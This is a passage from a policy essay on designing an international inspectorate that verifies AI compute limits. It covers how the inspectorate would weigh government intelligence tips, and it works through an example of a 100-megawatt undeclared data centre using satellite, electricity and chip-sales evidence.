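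The register would record who sent each tip, whom it accused, what it claimed and what the inspectors did about it. Blix sent all intelligence to one specialist, so outsiders could not check how that person chose among the tips. With a register, the inspectorate could publish yearly totals, and other governments might see that one informant had sent 30 tips about its rivals and none about its friends. This would help inspectors decide where to look harder, though it would not prove bias. The register would also attract spies, and when there are only a few informants, even totals could reveal who had accused whom. Publishing the totals after a delay would reduce that risk.

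Staff would check whether tips are independent by asking each government that supplied one whether its report drew on another government's, and would treat a refusal to answer as a yes. They could instead ignore agreement between governments and rely only on their own evidence, which would be quicker but would discard some real confirmation. Krawec credits the IAEA's success partly to comparing its different streams of information. But the same information can arrive through more than one stream. If an American official briefs a newspaper and the article enters the inspectorate's database, the article will seem to confirm the American tip.

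### Opening an inquiry

The threshold should have two levels. Any tip that names a place, an activity and a rough date would justify a letter to the accused state. A visit would also require either evidence that inspectors had found themselves, such as a large cooling plant in a satellite image, or the state's refusal to answer the letter. Some tips would be malicious, and the accused state would have to spend time answering them, but the cap of 20 visits a year would limit the harassment.

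The inspectorate's staff should decide on visits, though a Council with more than two members could stop a visit by a three-quarters vote. The alternative is to wait for a government to make a formal accusation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that no state has ever used its right to a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention's voting rule already favours an inspection, so the obstacle is probably governments' reluctance to make the accusation openly.

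Once it opened an inquiry, the inspectorate would have to give the accused state a specific summary of the evidence and, where safe, redacted copies. Full notice beforehand would be fairest, but timing matters more for AI than for nuclear material because an operator can delete files in minutes.

Scher and colleagues allow 24 hours between the decision to inspect and the inspectors' entry, during which officials may watch the site and search departing vehicles. The inspectorate could send the state its summary when the watch begins and the supporting documents once it has copied the site's logs. An honest state would then have to wait for some of the evidence. Officials watching the gate would catch a lorry full of chips but not somebody erasing records, so inspectors would have to treat missing logs as an open issue until the state explained them.

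### From the inspection to the audit

Under the draft agreement, the state that requests an inspection helps choose the team. It would be better to exclude citizens of both the accusing and accused states, as the test-ban treaty does, but many of the best AI specialists work in the United States and China, so a neutral team might be less expert. Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. Inspections also need many people. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), governments could carry out inspections now, but inspections cannot provide continuous monitoring.

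After the visit, the staff would label each claim confirmed, disproved or unresolved and cite the evidence for each label. The Council would vote only after that. An overall verdict would be quicker to write and would reveal less about what inspectors can detect, but it could hide bad documents, as it might have done with the files on Iran.

Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses to unresolved claims, from a request for clarification, through closer investigation and a temporary shutdown, to partial penalties. They want the penalties to deter a state from hiding a serious violation behind several ambiguous ones. But a penalty for an unproved breach would be hard to defend to a state that already thought the process was biased. A finding should come before any use of force, except perhaps when the accused state refuses entry.

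Under the ban on return flow, informants would learn only whether the equipment they had described was there. Washington and Beijing might refuse to join on those terms. The inspectorate could instead give every party the full results, which would treat them equally but reveal possible targets to all of them. A better concession would be to let experts from both powers study the results in a secure building and leave with only their conclusions.

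Finally, an auditor appointed by all the members would review the tips that inspectors did not pursue. Suppose the staff pursued 18 of 20 tips about one power's rivals but only 2 of 10 about its friends. The difference might be due to bias, or the second group might have been vaguer, and the auditor would have to read the files to find out. The Council could do this itself, but its members would be judging tips about their own friends. An outside auditor would be one more person who could leak, and it would still be impossible for the auditor to see tips that informants never sent.

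### Example: an American tip about a 100-megawatt data centre

Suppose the United States reports an undeclared data centre in a non-aligned state that has joined the agreement. It says the site draws 100 megawatts and that a Chinese company is training a model there above the legal limit. It supplies a satellite photograph and mentions intercepted calls that it will not release. The technical figures in this invented case are real.

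Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, so this site could hold roughly 100,000. If the chips were newer, the site might hold fewer but would probably have more total computing power. At the 2025 price Scher and colleagues give, about $500,000 for 16, the H100s would have cost around $3 billion.

A purchase that large should leave records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. They think a fuller search would leave only about a million unaccounted for. The inspectorate could ask chipmakers for their sales records. But Nvidia is American, so staff would have to make sure that its records and the tip did not come from the same source.

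Satellite images would probably show a data centre this big, because its cooling equipment is hard to mistake. The researcher Joshua Clymer wrote a program to find data centres in such images, and it found every one above 10 megawatts in its test sample. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. Thermal images may show that the site is running, because constant cooling keeps it at a steady temperature.

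Electricity records can show a steady load day and night, which would rule out offices. But cryptocurrency mines and smelters have a similar pattern, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 megawatts. The inspectorate would also need the local utility's cooperation, and a site with its own power station might not appear in the utility's records.

| Question | Satellite images | Electricity records | A visit |
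|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a large site with heavy cooling? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does it draw about 100 megawatts? | Rough estimate | Yes, if it uses the grid | Yes |
| Does it contain AI chips? | No | No | Yes |
| Is it training a model or serving users? | No | Perhaps, from detailed readings | Probably, from logs |
| Which model is it training, and how large is the run? | No | No | Only if the logs are complete and genuine |

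Inspectors would have the most trouble finding out what the company had trained. They could rerun part of the training to test the operator's logs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record the traffic between a data centre and the outside world, but does not deal with undeclared sites, where inspectors would arrive after training had started and would depend on records that the operator might have altered.

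The tip is specific enough to justify a letter to the government. Suppose the government replies that the site is a Bitcoin mine. A new satellite image and the utility's records would fit both accounts, but they would give inspectors their own evidence to justify a visit. Once inside, inspectors could settle the question quickly, because Bitcoin miners use specialised machines that cannot train AI models.

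If inspectors following an American tip found 90,000 AI chips and incomplete logs, they should report that the tip was right about the undeclared site but that the allegation of illegal training is unresolved. Staff should also check the register and satellite images for similar sites nearby. If one of these was undeclared and served an American company, and Washington had not mentioned it, inspectors should ask to visit it too.

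### Whether informants would stop sharing

If better secrecy brings in more tips, as Carnegie and Carson found, an AI inspectorate that told accused states more would probably receive fewer. It could do without many of the tips about very large sites, since images and sales records would also reveal those sites. Losing tips would matter more for small sites, where an informant's source may be the only evidence.

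Reports from whistleblowers could replace some of those tips. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, not including staff at Microsoft, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, so a large secret project would be hard to keep quiet. They warn, however, that as AI does more of the research, fewer people will know what a project is doing. Scher and colleagues propose offering whistleblowers asylum. But a whistleblower may be working for a foreign intelligence service, so the register should include whistleblower reports too.

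### Whether the procedure would be too slow

How much delay matters depends on the limit governments choose. An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second. If 100,000 of them ran at half that speed, they would pass a limit of 10²⁴ operations in under three hours. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the limit at 10²⁷, which the same chips would take almost four months to reach.

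Allowing five days for an explanation and one for access would therefore be tolerable under the higher limit. Under the lower limit, the site could do about 50 times the permitted work in those six days. Skipping the explanation would not solve the problem, because a three-hour run would finish before the 24-hour notice expired.

A temporary shutdown would protect other countries better than a rushed finding. The accused state could switch the site off while it prepared its reply, and thermal images or electricity records would help to show whether it had complied. At $2 an hour for each H100, the price Baker and colleagues use in one calculation, six idle days would cost about $29 million, roughly 1 per cent of what the chips cost. The inspectorate could make the accuser pay if the tip was frivolous, as under the test-ban treaty.

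### Whether inspections would expose trade secrets

Companies have good reason to fear that inspectors might copy a model or its code. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* describes a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board on how to verify claims about advanced AI without undermining confidentiality.

Under a detailed proposal by Harack and colleagues, the operator would first hand over a short code that commits it to a set of files without revealing them. It would later send the encrypted files to a data centre in a neutral country, under the joint control of both sides. Computers there would confirm that the files matched the code, test them and release only the result. If that failed to settle a dispute, a few people could read the files and accept limits on their travel afterwards. Harack and colleagues think such checks are not possible today but could be after about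 five years of serious work.

Until then, inspectors could count chips and read electricity meters, which reveals little about a model. That would be enough to show that a state had failed to declare a site, but not that it had trained an illegal model.

### Whether routine checks could replace tips

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate, probably too low, that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. If each team visited one site a week for 45 weeks a year, between 8 and 30 teams could visit them all annually. An international body could afford that even if the true number of sites were several times higher. Visiting every site would also be the best protection against selectivity, because no informant would decide which of these sites inspectors visited.

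Routine visits would not find a disguised site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that someone could hide 100,000 H100s under the sea, but that hiding them underground or in an ordinary-looking industrial building would be easier. Random visits to factories with large, steady electricity use might find some of these sites.

The need for tips will probably grow as training takes less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a project that needs 100,000 H100s today would need about 11,000 in two years and 3,700 in three. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites become unreliable for finding sites with fewer than about 10,000. To depend less on American and Chinese tips, an inspectorate would have to locate and register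 existing chips early, while a dangerous project still needs a site large enough to see from space.
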